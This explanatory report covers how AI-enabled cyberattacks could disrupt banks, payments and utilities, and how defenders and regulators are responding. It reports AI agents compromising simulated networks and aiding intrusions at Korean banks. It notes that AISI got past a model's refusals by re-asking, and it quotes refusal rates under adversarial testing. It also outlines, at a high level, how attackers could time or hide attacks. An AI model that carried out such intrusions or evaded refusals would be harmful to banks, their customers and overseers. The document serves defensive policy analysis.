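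## What it takes to disrupt banks and payments

Most money in a bank exists only as a record. When one bank pays another, a central bank or clearing company lowers one balance and raises the other. An intruder in a bank's systems could steal money by ordering payments in the bank's name, stop the bank from making payments, or alter the records so that nobody can be sure who owns what.

| Harm | What the attacker must reach | Main controls |
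|---|---|---|
| Theft | The system that sends payment orders, and accounts from which someone can collect the money | Approval by two people, limits on amounts, other banks' checks, recall of suspicious payments |
| Loss of service | The bank's main servers, or those of a supplier | Backups, spare sites, manual procedures, loans from the central bank |
| Corrupted records | The ledger, and also the copies and logs that would reveal the change | Reconciliation, offline backups, the power to halt payments |

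Intruders can also copy customers' data, as they did with the help of AI agents at three South Korean banks in 2026, but this does not stop payments.

### Theft

In February 2016, thieves used the computers of Bangladesh's central bank to send 35 fraudulent orders over SWIFT, the messaging network for international transfers. They tried to move $951 million from Bangladesh's dollar reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million.

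It held back the other 30, partly because the address of the receiving branch in Manila contained the word "Jupiter", which also appeared on a sanctions list. A bank forwarding $20 million to Sri Lanka noticed that the thieves had misspelled "foundation", and the money was returned. The remaining $81 million, or 8.5% of what the thieves had tried to transfer, went to the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. Bangladesh had recovered only about $15 million by the end of the year.

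Banks normally catch false payments through reconciliation, which means comparing their own list of payments with the statement from the bank that holds the account. The thieves delayed this by disabling the printer that kept a paper record of SWIFT messages. They also sent the orders just before the weekend in Bangladesh, and the Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. The delay mattered because a bank usually can't cancel a large transfer after it goes through. If it discovers a fraud, it has to ask the receiving bank to freeze or return the money.

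A daily cap on payments limits losses even if nobody notices the fraud. If Bangladesh and the New York Fed had agreed on a cap of $50 million a day, the thieves would have got about half as much out of the account. After the theft, SWIFT also began requiring members to separate their payment computers from the rest of the office network. AI agents have taken control of ordinary computers on simulated company networks, but doing the same at a bank would therefore not be enough to send fraudulent payment orders.

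An AI agent wouldn't have misspelled "foundation", and it could quickly study a bank's procedures, work that used to take intruders months. But the thieves also needed people to open accounts in Manila and move the money through the casinos before anyone froze it, and AI helps much less with that.

### Loss of service

Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, is the most common way for criminals to stop a financial company from working. On 8 November 2023, it hit the New York brokerage of ICBC, the world's largest bank by assets. The brokerage, which settles US government bond trades for clients, had to disconnect its systems, and a messenger reportedly carried settlement details to other firms on a USB stick. The brokerage temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that handles most such settlements. ICBC had to put more capital into the brokerage, but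 the bond market kept working. The attackers reportedly used a flaw in Citrix network equipment that the manufacturer had patched four weeks earlier.

A failure at one supplier can affect many banks at once. C-Edge Technologies runs banking software for small Indian banks. When ransomware hit the company in July 2024, the operator of India's retail payment systems disconnected it to protect the rest of the network. Customers of about 300 banks could not use cash machines or instant payments until the operator reconnected C-Edge the next day. Together these banks handled only about 0.5% of the country's payments, so the number of institutions affected is a poor measure of the amount of money involved.

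The disconnection that stopped payments in India also contained the attack, so a short outage can be a sign that the defences are working. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) describes a similar case from March 2020. Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, disconnected its own servers in response to an apparent ransomware attack, and some customers lost access to payments.

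Backups limit how long an outage lasts if the intruder can't reach them. An intruder with an administrator's account may be able to delete any copy connected to the network, so careful banks keep some copies offline and practise restoring them.

### Corrupted records

If an intruder lowers one customer's balance by $100 and raises another's by the same amount, the bank's total deposits stay the same, so checking the total won't reveal the change. But the bank could recalculate every balance from its list of transactions and find no such transfer. To hide the change, the intruder would have to alter that list too, and the customer might still have an old statement. For payments between banks, the other bank and the central bank have their own records.

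Backups can be less useful after tampering than after an outage. If an intruder has been altering balances for 30 days and the bank keeps 14 daily copies, every copy contains errors. The bank then needs an older copy and a trustworthy list of all transactions since. Meanwhile, it may have to stop payments, because sending the wrong amounts could make the problem worse. Eisenbach and colleagues warn that legal disputes over who owns what could greatly lengthen the recovery. According to Dark Reading's *NY Fed Reveals Implications of Cyberattack on US Financial System* (2020), they expect reconciling the records would be an "unprecedented" process.

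Known attackers have mostly altered records to steal. In 2012 and 2013, thieves broke into card-processing companies and raised the limits on a few prepaid cards, and their accomplices withdrew about $45 million from cash machines. Scrambling a whole ledger would bring a thief no money, but it would be more attractive to a state that wanted to damage an enemy's economy. The attacker would have to stay hidden until the false records had spread into the backups.

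### If a large bank could not pay for a day

Eisenbach and colleagues, who worked at the New York Fed, estimated how far the damage would spread if an attack stopped one large bank from sending payments. They used the actual payments of 2018 on Fedwire, the Fed's system for large transfers, which carried about $2.85 trillion on an average day. In their main scenario:

1. One of the five most active banks can receive payments but can't send any for a whole day. This is realistic, because Fedwire credits incoming money even if the receiving bank's own computers are down.
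2. All other banks carry on paying as usual, and regulators do nothing.
3. The researchers recalculate how much money each bank would have had in its account at the Fed at the end of the day.
4. They count a bank as impaired if that amount is unusually low for the bank.

They define "unusually low" by the bank's own record over the previous 30 days:

threshold = average balance − 2 × standard deviation

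The standard deviation measures how much the balance normally varies. For example, a bank that typically ends the day with $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, has a threshold of $8 billion. If it fails to receive $2.5 billion from the attacked bank, it ends the day with $7.5 billion and counts as impaired.

On average, an attack impaired 6% of the other banks, but these tended to be very large and so held 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), gives a lower average of 31% of the network, which is the better figure to quote because it is more recent.

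The bank in the example still has $7.5 billion and can go on paying, so neither figure is the share of the banking system that would collapse. The study assumes that the attack succeeds, so it doesn't estimate how likely one is. It shows that trouble at one large bank would reach other large banks on the same day, because they send one another so much money. The top five banks account for nearly half of all payments on Fedwire.

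#### When other banks hold on to their money

Banks that don't receive expected payments may stop sending their own. Some did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged banks' offices and communications in Manhattan. Eisenbach and colleagues modelled this by assuming that a bank makes no more payments that day once its outgoing payments exceed its incoming ones by more than they had at any moment that year.

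This raised the share of impaired banks only slightly, but the unsent payments could exceed 2.5 times the value of everything the US economy produces in a day. The comparison makes the amount sound larger than it is. US output in 2018 was about $20.6 trillion, or $82 billion for each of the 250 days on which Fedwire was open. The unsent payments would be worth

2.5 × $82 billion ≈ $206 billion

which is about 7% of a normal day's traffic on Fedwire. Most of them would be transfers between financial institutions, not companies paying their suppliers or staff.

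A longer outage would be much worse. The average shortfall across the system grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth. The Fed could lend banks the missing money, as it did in 1985, when a software fault forced the Bank of New York to borrow more than $20 billion overnight. It could also relax its rules on how much cash banks must hold. But lending wouldn't repair a bank's damaged ledger or enable it to pass the money on if it couldn't send payments.

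#### What an informed attacker could add

Payment traffic varies over the year, so an attacker could increase the effect of an attack by choosing the day. An attack timed for publicly known busy periods had about 11% more effect than one on an average day. The increase was 25% if the attacker knew when a particular bank makes its largest payments, and 63% if the attacker chose the worst day of the year. No real attacker could count on the 63%, because identifying the worst day requires hindsight about the whole network. The 25% is more plausible. Eisenbach and colleagues note that intruders hid inside Mexico's Bancomext and the Bank of Chile for long periods before stealing money, and an intruder who wanted disruption could use that time to study payments.

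### How one failure becomes many

The greatest danger to the financial system is that many institutions fail at the same time. Suppose that each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of being out of action on a given day. If the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks are out on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the banks all depend on a single supplier that has a 1% chance of failing that day, the average number of outages is the same, but the chance that all 100 are out is 1%.

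Eisenbach and colleagues found such a supplier in regulators' records. It managed data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks, and an attack that stopped all of them from making payments would impair banks with 60% of total assets. The 60% includes the supplier's own clients, while the 38% for an attack on a single bank excludes that bank, so comparing the two figures overstates how much more damage an attack on the supplier would do.

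Small banks can also endanger large ones. On 23 of the 250 payment days in 2018, an attack on a well-chosen group of banks with under $10 billion in assets each could have pushed one of the top five below its threshold. The group needed 24 banks on average. Including small US branches of foreign banks raised the number of days to 180. Small banks can have this effect partly because a large bank is sometimes already close to its threshold.

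Shared software creates the same problem even if the banks have no supplier in common. The IMF argues in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) that AI makes it more likely that someone will find and attack weaknesses in widely used systems at many institutions at once. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues point out in *A Mythos moment?* (2026) that each bank also has too little reason to look for such flaws. If 200 banks use a program with a flaw that could cost each of them $1 million, and finding it would cost $5 million, no bank gains by searching alone, although together they could lose $200 million.

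#### Loss of confidence

People may move their money because they don't know which banks are safe. An attack can stop customers from withdrawing money from the affected bank, which removes the usual advantage of withdrawing before others do. But customers of other banks can still withdraw, and rumours could lead them to do so even if no one has attacked their bank.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, describes several hypothetical scenarios in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). In one, criminals with advanced AI repeatedly attack small banks and cryptocurrency companies. Most of the banks survive, but customers gradually move their deposits to larger ones. In the most severe scenario, a hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information.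 The ESRB attaches no probabilities to these scenarios, so they explain how a crisis could develop but not how likely one is.

### How authorities responded to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026. Within days, the White House called in representatives of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley and urged them to look for the kinds of weakness the model could find, according to a news report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Is Cracking Open Banking Before Quantum Gets the Chance*. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

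Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries. The FSB began collecting its members' information on the model in April, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). In May, Reuters (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic would, at Bailey's request, brief the FSB on weaknesses the model had found in the financial system.

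#### Advice to banks

FS-ISAC, an organisation through which financial companies share information about cyber threats, made nine recommendations in *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*. The paper refers to recent announcements about AI models' ability to find and combine flaws, but doesn't name Mythos Preview. It tells companies to assume that attackers are already exploiting every known vulnerability, or soon will be, and to fix flaws within days instead of weeks. It also recommends replacing software that its makers no longer support, isolating systems from one another so that an intruder can't move freely, and preparing to contain an attack quickly even if this interrupts a service.

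Patching faster also carries risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites an estimate that this cost large US companies more than $5 billion. The FSB warned in June that rushed or badly executed patches could add to banks' problems, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026). FS-ISAC's main safeguard against bad patches is automated testing of every change. Testing makes sense for software a bank controls, but it can't remove the danger of a faulty update that a supplier installs on thousands of customers' machines at once.

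#### From "prepared" to a higher risk

On 22 April a group of British financial institutions and authorities convened by the Bank of England said the industry was "prepared" for advanced AI, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Officials soon sounded more worried. In May the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank and the Treasury said in a joint statement that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. In July the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found a "significant increase" in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses.

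Bailey (2026) told the chair of the parliamentary committee on the Treasury, in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, that the Bank was considering whether its present standard for recovery was still adequate. It might expect the most important companies to be able to rebuild their systems from empty machines in an isolated environment, or to have a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service while the main system is down. The Bank would also pay more attention to attacks on several companies at once when it tests the financial system.

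The industry could be well prepared, as the group claimed, and still face a growing threat, as the Bank later warned. But the Bank would probably not reconsider its recovery standard if it thought existing preparations were clearly sufficient.

At the end of August, FSB (2026) published Bailey's letter to the G20's finance ministers and called AI's effect on cyber risk "the most immediate concern". The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* and other news reports presented this as the most immediate concern for the whole financial system. But in the FSB's summary, the phrase directly follows a sentence about advanced AI models, so it may mean only the most immediate concern about AI. Bailey also warned in the letter about government debt and borrowing in the stock market.

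### The arguments for alarm and for calm

The main reasons for alarm are that many institutions share the same flaws and that attacks are getting cheaper. Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, estimate that a full attack on a company network would use about 100 million tokens and cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, or as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. These are costs per attempt, and a cheap model may never succeed. But GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy show that a highly capable model can be cheap too. All of these amounts are trivial compared with the money in a bank's accounts, so cost will not deter a thief who has access to a capable model.

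People less worried about attacks on banks can point out that banks are among the best-defended companies and that several large ones got early access to the new models. The IMF notes that specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source software because outsiders can't read its code. Most past attacks harmed one institution and left the rest of the financial system working. In his July letter, Bailey wrote that success in simulations did not show that AI could reliably attack well-defended real targets, but he acknowledged that the models had repeatedly overcome limitations that once seemed important.

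The Zero Energy results and the intrusions at South Korean banks have since somewhat weakened the argument that there is little cause for alarm. But nobody has publicly shown an AI agent stopping a bank's payments, sending false payment orders or corrupting a ledger. Banks can practise for an outage, and regulators can lend them money or close them for a day while they recover.

Banks have a reason to play down the risk because they want customers to feel safe, while regulators have a reason to stress it because they would be blamed for failing to warn of a disaster. On the evidence so far, more thefts and short outages are likely, and a simultaneous outage at many banks through a shared supplier is plausible. A long failure of a major country's payment system would probably require corrupting records or destroying backups at several important institutions, which is much harder.

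#### Smaller banks and poorer countries

The reassuring arguments apply least to small banks. Many security costs, such as specialist staff and software licences, don't shrink in proportion to the size of the bank. The ESRB expects AI to widen the gap between well-equipped institutions and the rest. Small banks often rely on a shared supplier that can afford better security than they could alone, but a failure at that supplier can disrupt them all at once, as happened in India.

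Poorer countries have a similar problem at the national level. After the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, a police investigator said the bank had no firewall and used second-hand network switches that cost $10. The IMF expects attackers to look for countries with weak defences. According to Seers, Bailey warned that many countries have no system for managing the use of advanced AI models.

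Early access has not depended on need either. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview mainly to US organisations. The ESRB reports that some EU institutions later got access and then lost it because of US export controls. If even wealthy European banks can't depend on having the best defensive tools, banks in poorer countries have even less reason to expect them before attackers get similar models.

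## Whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers use them

When an AI model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the bank isn't protected until somebody writes a fix and the bank installs it. Until then, anyone else who knows about the flaw can use it. The same is true of utilities, which usually take longer to install fixes.

### Measuring exposure

Exposure is the time between the first exploitation of a flaw and the installation of a fix. It is easiest to count both dates from the day the patch comes out. If attackers first use the flaw on day e and the owner installs the patch on day p, then

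exposure = p − e

The value of e is negative if attackers start before the patch exists. If they start after the owner has installed it, the exposure is zero. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's security company, and gives an estimated mean e of −7 days for 2025. With that value, an owner who takes 30 days to install a patch is exposed for 30 − (−7) = 37 days.

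In 2018, by comparison, the mean was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Time from patch release to installation | Exposure with the 2025 mean | Exposure with the 2018 mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 days | none |
| 1 day | 8 days | none |
| 30 days | 37 days | none |
| 60 days | 67 days | none |
| 1 year | 372 days | 302 days |

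In 2018, a system owner who patched every month or two would have fixed a flaw before the average attacker used it. In 2025, attackers on average began using a flaw a week before its patch existed, so an owner who took 30 days to install the patch was exposed for 37 days. Cutting that delay to one day still helps a great deal, because it removes 29 of the 37 days. Cutting it from one day to one hour removes less than one more day, and faster patching cannot shorten the week before the patch exists.

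During that week, owners can block attacks or disconnect the affected system only if somebody has noticed them. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, recommends shared firewalls whose operators can add a blocking rule within hours. Such a rule protects a system before its owner installs the patch, though attackers may find a way around it.

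A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier. Kutscher describes spies who stayed in network devices for nearly 400 days, using software that routinely survived restarts and ordinary clean-ups.

### What the seven-day figure measures

Mandiant measures the time to exploit from the release of a patch. CERT-EU describes the same figure as the time to exploit "newly disclosed vulnerabilities", which is slightly different because a flaw can become public before a patch exists.

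The mean covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed exploitation in 2025. That was about twice the previous year's count, but a tiny share of the tens of thousands of flaws disclosed each year.

A mean can also be far from the typical case. If attackers exploited one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the mean time from patch to exploitation would be about −7 days, even though owners had time to patch nine of the ten. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that in 2023 attackers exploited 97 of 138 flaws before a patch existed, yet the mean was five days after release. Attackers evidently took a long time to exploit some of the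 other 41.

Most owners of vulnerable software are not the first to be attacked. At least two groups exploited a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft fixed it in July 2025, and three more exploited it afterwards. Prompt patching would have stopped the later groups. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the cyber agencies of five English-speaking countries, which found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the first two years after its disclosure. Many owners evidently leave flaws open long after a patch is available.

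Qualys, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, tracked 52 prominent flaws that attackers had used. System owners fixed 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them, so owners were faster for about six. Half of the 52 had a working exploit before anyone disclosed them, so faster patching might have made a difference for about 20. These are a vendor's figures for flaws that drew attention, and they probably make the general situation look worse than it is.

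The seven-day figure is weak evidence about AI. Most of the fall happened before AI agents could do much hacking, since the mean had already reached −1 day in 2024. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Patching also can prevent only some intrusions. In the cases Mandiant investigated, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw 32% of the time and by deceiving someone over the phone 11% of the time.

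### Why utilities patch more slowly than banks

Power stations and water plants run around the clock, so a patch often has to wait for a planned shutdown. If a plant shuts down once a year and patches come out evenly throughout the year, the average patch waits about 183 days, and the average exposure is 190 days. After changing a safety system, the operator may also have to repeat tests or obtain a new approval, because the old certificate covered the earlier version. Some equipment stays in service for decades without new patches and remains exposed indefinitely.

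Patching also protects a utility less than it protects an office, because many industrial controllers accept commands from anyone who can reach them. For utilities, keeping intruders away from these controllers matters more than updating quickly.

Banks have more freedom to patch than grid operators do, because a large bank usually runs its main systems on several servers and can patch one while the others handle payments. CERT-EU puts the typical patch cycle in large organisations at 30 to 60 days, and recommends fixing critical flaws in internet-facing systems within days. A bank can probably do this for ordinary servers. Old banking programs that few of its staff understand will be harder to fix, and if the software belongs to a supplier, the bank has to wait for the supplier's patch.

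### The case for defenders

A developer can search its own source code before release, while an attacker who wants to break into commercial software often has only the compiled program. Anthropic reports that in three weeks companies used one of its products to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. It says much of this speed came from not having to go through volunteer maintainers. The figure comes from the product's seller and is not broken down by severity, but it shows that a developer in full control of its code can fix many flaws quickly.

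Defenders' advantage from having the source code is smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read the code too. It may also shrink for commercial software. CERT-EU notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for verified defenders, can analyse compiled programs. Attackers will presumably get models that can do the same.

Once owners install a fix, it also makes the flaw permanently useless to every attacker, and CERT-EU expects software to have fewer flaws in the long term. It attributes the current flood of discoveries to decades of vendors spending too little on security, not to software getting worse. The number of flaws will fall only if developers remove old ones faster than they add new ones. AI could help by checking new code before release, but it also helps people write far more code.

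*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) describes how defence might develop. AI would first make vulnerability researchers more productive, and companies would then turn the researchers' tools into a routine service. Later, software developers would find and repair flaws automatically before release. Eventually, organisations might patch other companies' products without waiting for the vendor.

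That last step would shorten the period before a fix exists, which owners cannot do by patching faster. But Adkins and colleagues point out that a customer's patch might be wrong or incompatible, and that it is unclear who would be liable. They call all of these developments speculation. CERT-EU has already built part of such a system with publicly available models. Its agents test an application, write a patch for each confirmed flaw and can submit the change to the developers for review.

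### The case for attackers during the transition

An attacker can succeed with one flaw that the developers missed. Suppose an attacker's model could find ten flaws in a product, and the developers have a 90% chance of having removed each one. If the chances are independent, at least one flaw remains with a probability of

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The developers would need a 99% chance of fixing each flaw to bring this down to about 10%. The example is somewhat too pessimistic, because developers with a similar model will tend to find the same flaws as the attacker, and a single flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a whole network. But the example shows why fixing most flaws may not be enough.

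Patches themselves help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developer changed and work out what the flaw was. Adkins and colleagues mention researchers who quickly reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. Developers usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw, to give owners time to install the patch. That delay protects owners much less if a model can reconstruct the details from the patch.

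Defenders also have more to check, according to CERT-EU, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender must assess every report and make sure each fix is correct. The curl project closed its bug bounty in January 2026, and in April HackerOne stopped accepting new reports in a programme for open-source software, because people could not keep up with reviewing AI-generated reports and fixing the flaws.

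Both cases can be true, since defenders could be in more danger next year and safer in ten years. How long the dangerous period lasts depends largely on how fast people fix the flaws that AI finds.

### How fast maintainers are fixing flaws

Anthropic's records of open-source flaws are the best public evidence, and they show a growing backlog. As of 22 May 2026, 1,499 of the flaws the company had reported were not known to be fixed. By 2 November, the number was 4,458.

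Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in those 164 days, or 3.2 a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. They don't seem to be speeding up. Garrity put the total at 421 in late August, which implies about 3.4 fixes a day before then and 3.1 afterwards.

These calculations probably overstate the problem, because some reports need no fix. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found in November that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them, but some duplicates may remain. Other reports are false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. If only half of the backlog needed a fix, clearing it would still take almost two years. The count of fixes is also uncertain, because Garrity found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger when the company's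 dashboard showed 421.

Anthropic says a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws, which may be why it looks so much better than the backlog. Several maintainers told the company they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic also acknowledges that a fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it.

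Commercial developers appear to be faster. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws it found in one version of Firefox. Anthropic reports that a release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Schneier complained in Schneier on Security that developers had patched almost none of Project Glasswing's discoveries. His complaint fits the early open-source figures much better than it fits Mozilla.

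### Who gets the strongest models first

AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with 12 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services and Apple, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for using the restricted model, according to Quartz (2026).

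Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It says the new group includes power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, sectors with little representation among the first partners. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic also began letting partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. Sharing matters because a flaw in one partner's software may also exist in a product whose maker has no access.

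The partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws, but Anthropic's May update does not include a total for how many of them were fixed. Mozilla's result therefore remains the clearest evidence that the programme made a major product safer.

OpenAI runs a similar initiative called Daybreak, which gives verified defenders access to its models and tools. Sixteen security and consulting companies, including IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, can offer the models through their own services, according to CyberScoop. A bank or utility could benefit without its own AI specialists. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* describes another part of Daybreak, Patch the Planet, which involves open-source maintainers and the security company Trail of Bits.

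*OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, partly to protect critical infrastructure. This could help small utilities and banks that can't afford such tools, if they have staff to install the fixes.

Before launching Daybreak in May 2026, OpenAI reported that its tool Codex Security had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Quartz. "Contributed to" could mean anything from finding a flaw to checking the patch, so this total isn't comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI's tools have helped find flaws in software including Firefox, Apple's Safari browser and the OpenBSD and FreeBSD operating systems, according to SecurityBrief UK.

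OpenAI planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to more defenders through Daybreak. Other customers get a version that is meant to refuse such requests. When OpenAI tried to trick the models in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts for misuse, so the share of forbidden requests that would succeed in practice is probably lower than the 8.5% that Astra failed to refuse.

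### How long the head start lasts

Restrictions on access to closed models stop mattering once an open-weight model can do the same work. AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones and found that the open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

| Open-weight model | Type of test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
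|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones, a simulated network, where it got less far than a closed model released seven months earlier. But it cost much less to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at DeepSeek's advertised price, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again a few times.

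The estimate is based on two models, and AISI did little to get the best performance out of them, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But both matched closed models from before the large improvements of April 2026, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat those improvements as quickly.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh uses a lag of four to six months for open-weight models and expects them to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating at the start of September 2026. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a date between January and April 2027, so "during 2027" allows a much longer delay. By the same calculation, an open-weight model would match Claude Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Independent tests of the newest open-weight models would therefore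 be a good early check on the forecast.

A head start of four to seven months is short for the work defenders have to do. At the recent pace, open-source maintainers would fix only about 400 to 700 of the flaws Anthropic has reported in that time. A bank that patches every 60 days could install two or three rounds of updates, but a plant that can patch only during a yearly shutdown might install none.

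### Measures that don't depend on fast patching

Owners can protect a system even from flaws that nobody has found or fixed by disconnecting it from the internet, which puts it out of an outside attacker's direct reach. In 2025 the three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's investigations were all zero-days in business software on internet-facing servers. A company that kept those servers behind a private network would have been much harder to attack, even before a patch existed. The attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 also came through controllers that anyone could reach online. Keeping systems off the open internet is the best-supported of the measures, although a bank can't take its customer website offline, and an intruder may still get in by deceiving an employee.

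The evidence is more mixed for segmentation, which means dividing a network so that control of one part doesn't give control of the rest. Firewalls and separate zones slowed the models in Booz Allen's laboratory but didn't stop them, and separate account systems didn't protect Zero Energy. But nobody was responding to alerts in AISI's test, and a barrier that delays an intruder is most useful when staff act during the delay. Most companies are currently far too slow for that. According to Help Net Security, organisations that discovered an intrusion themselves in 2025 took about nine days to do so, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to take over its target.

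The case for separating backups is stronger. Mandiant investigated ransomware attacks in which intruders deliberately destroyed the victims' means of recovery. In one, they deleted millions of backup files from cloud storage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends keeping backups outside the company's normal account system, in a form that nobody can alter, and practising recovery from them. The attacks show that intruders can destroy backups they can reach, but Mandiant doesn't compare the victims' recovery times with those of companies that had separated their backups.

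Manual operation limits the harm after an attacker has taken over the controls. Ukrainian crews restored power within hours in 2015 by closing circuit breakers by hand, and the damage at American water utilities in 2026 depended partly on whether staff could take over manually. Manual operation works best where equipment is simple and a few people can reach all of it. It would be little use to a large bank, which handles far too many payments for staff to process on paper. The nearest equivalent for a bank is a stand-in facility like the one the Bank of England is considering.

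The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, has set operators of critical infrastructure a more ambitious target of being able to run their vital systems for three months while isolated from other networks. Three months would cover the 37 or 67 days of exposure in the earlier examples and give engineers time to rebuild the office network before reconnecting it. But the operator would lose remote monitoring, suppliers' online support and automatic data exchange with other companies, and would need enough staff on site to replace them.

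There is little direct evidence that operators can manage three months of isolation. The closest precedent is Ukraine, where electricity distributors ran parts of their networks by hand for months after the 2015 attack. Their crews were used to working that way, and a company that has automated its substations and reduced its staff might not be able to do the same. Isolation also doesn't remove malicious software that is already installed. A program set to open circuit breakers on a certain date would still run, so operators have to check their control systems before they rely on isolation.
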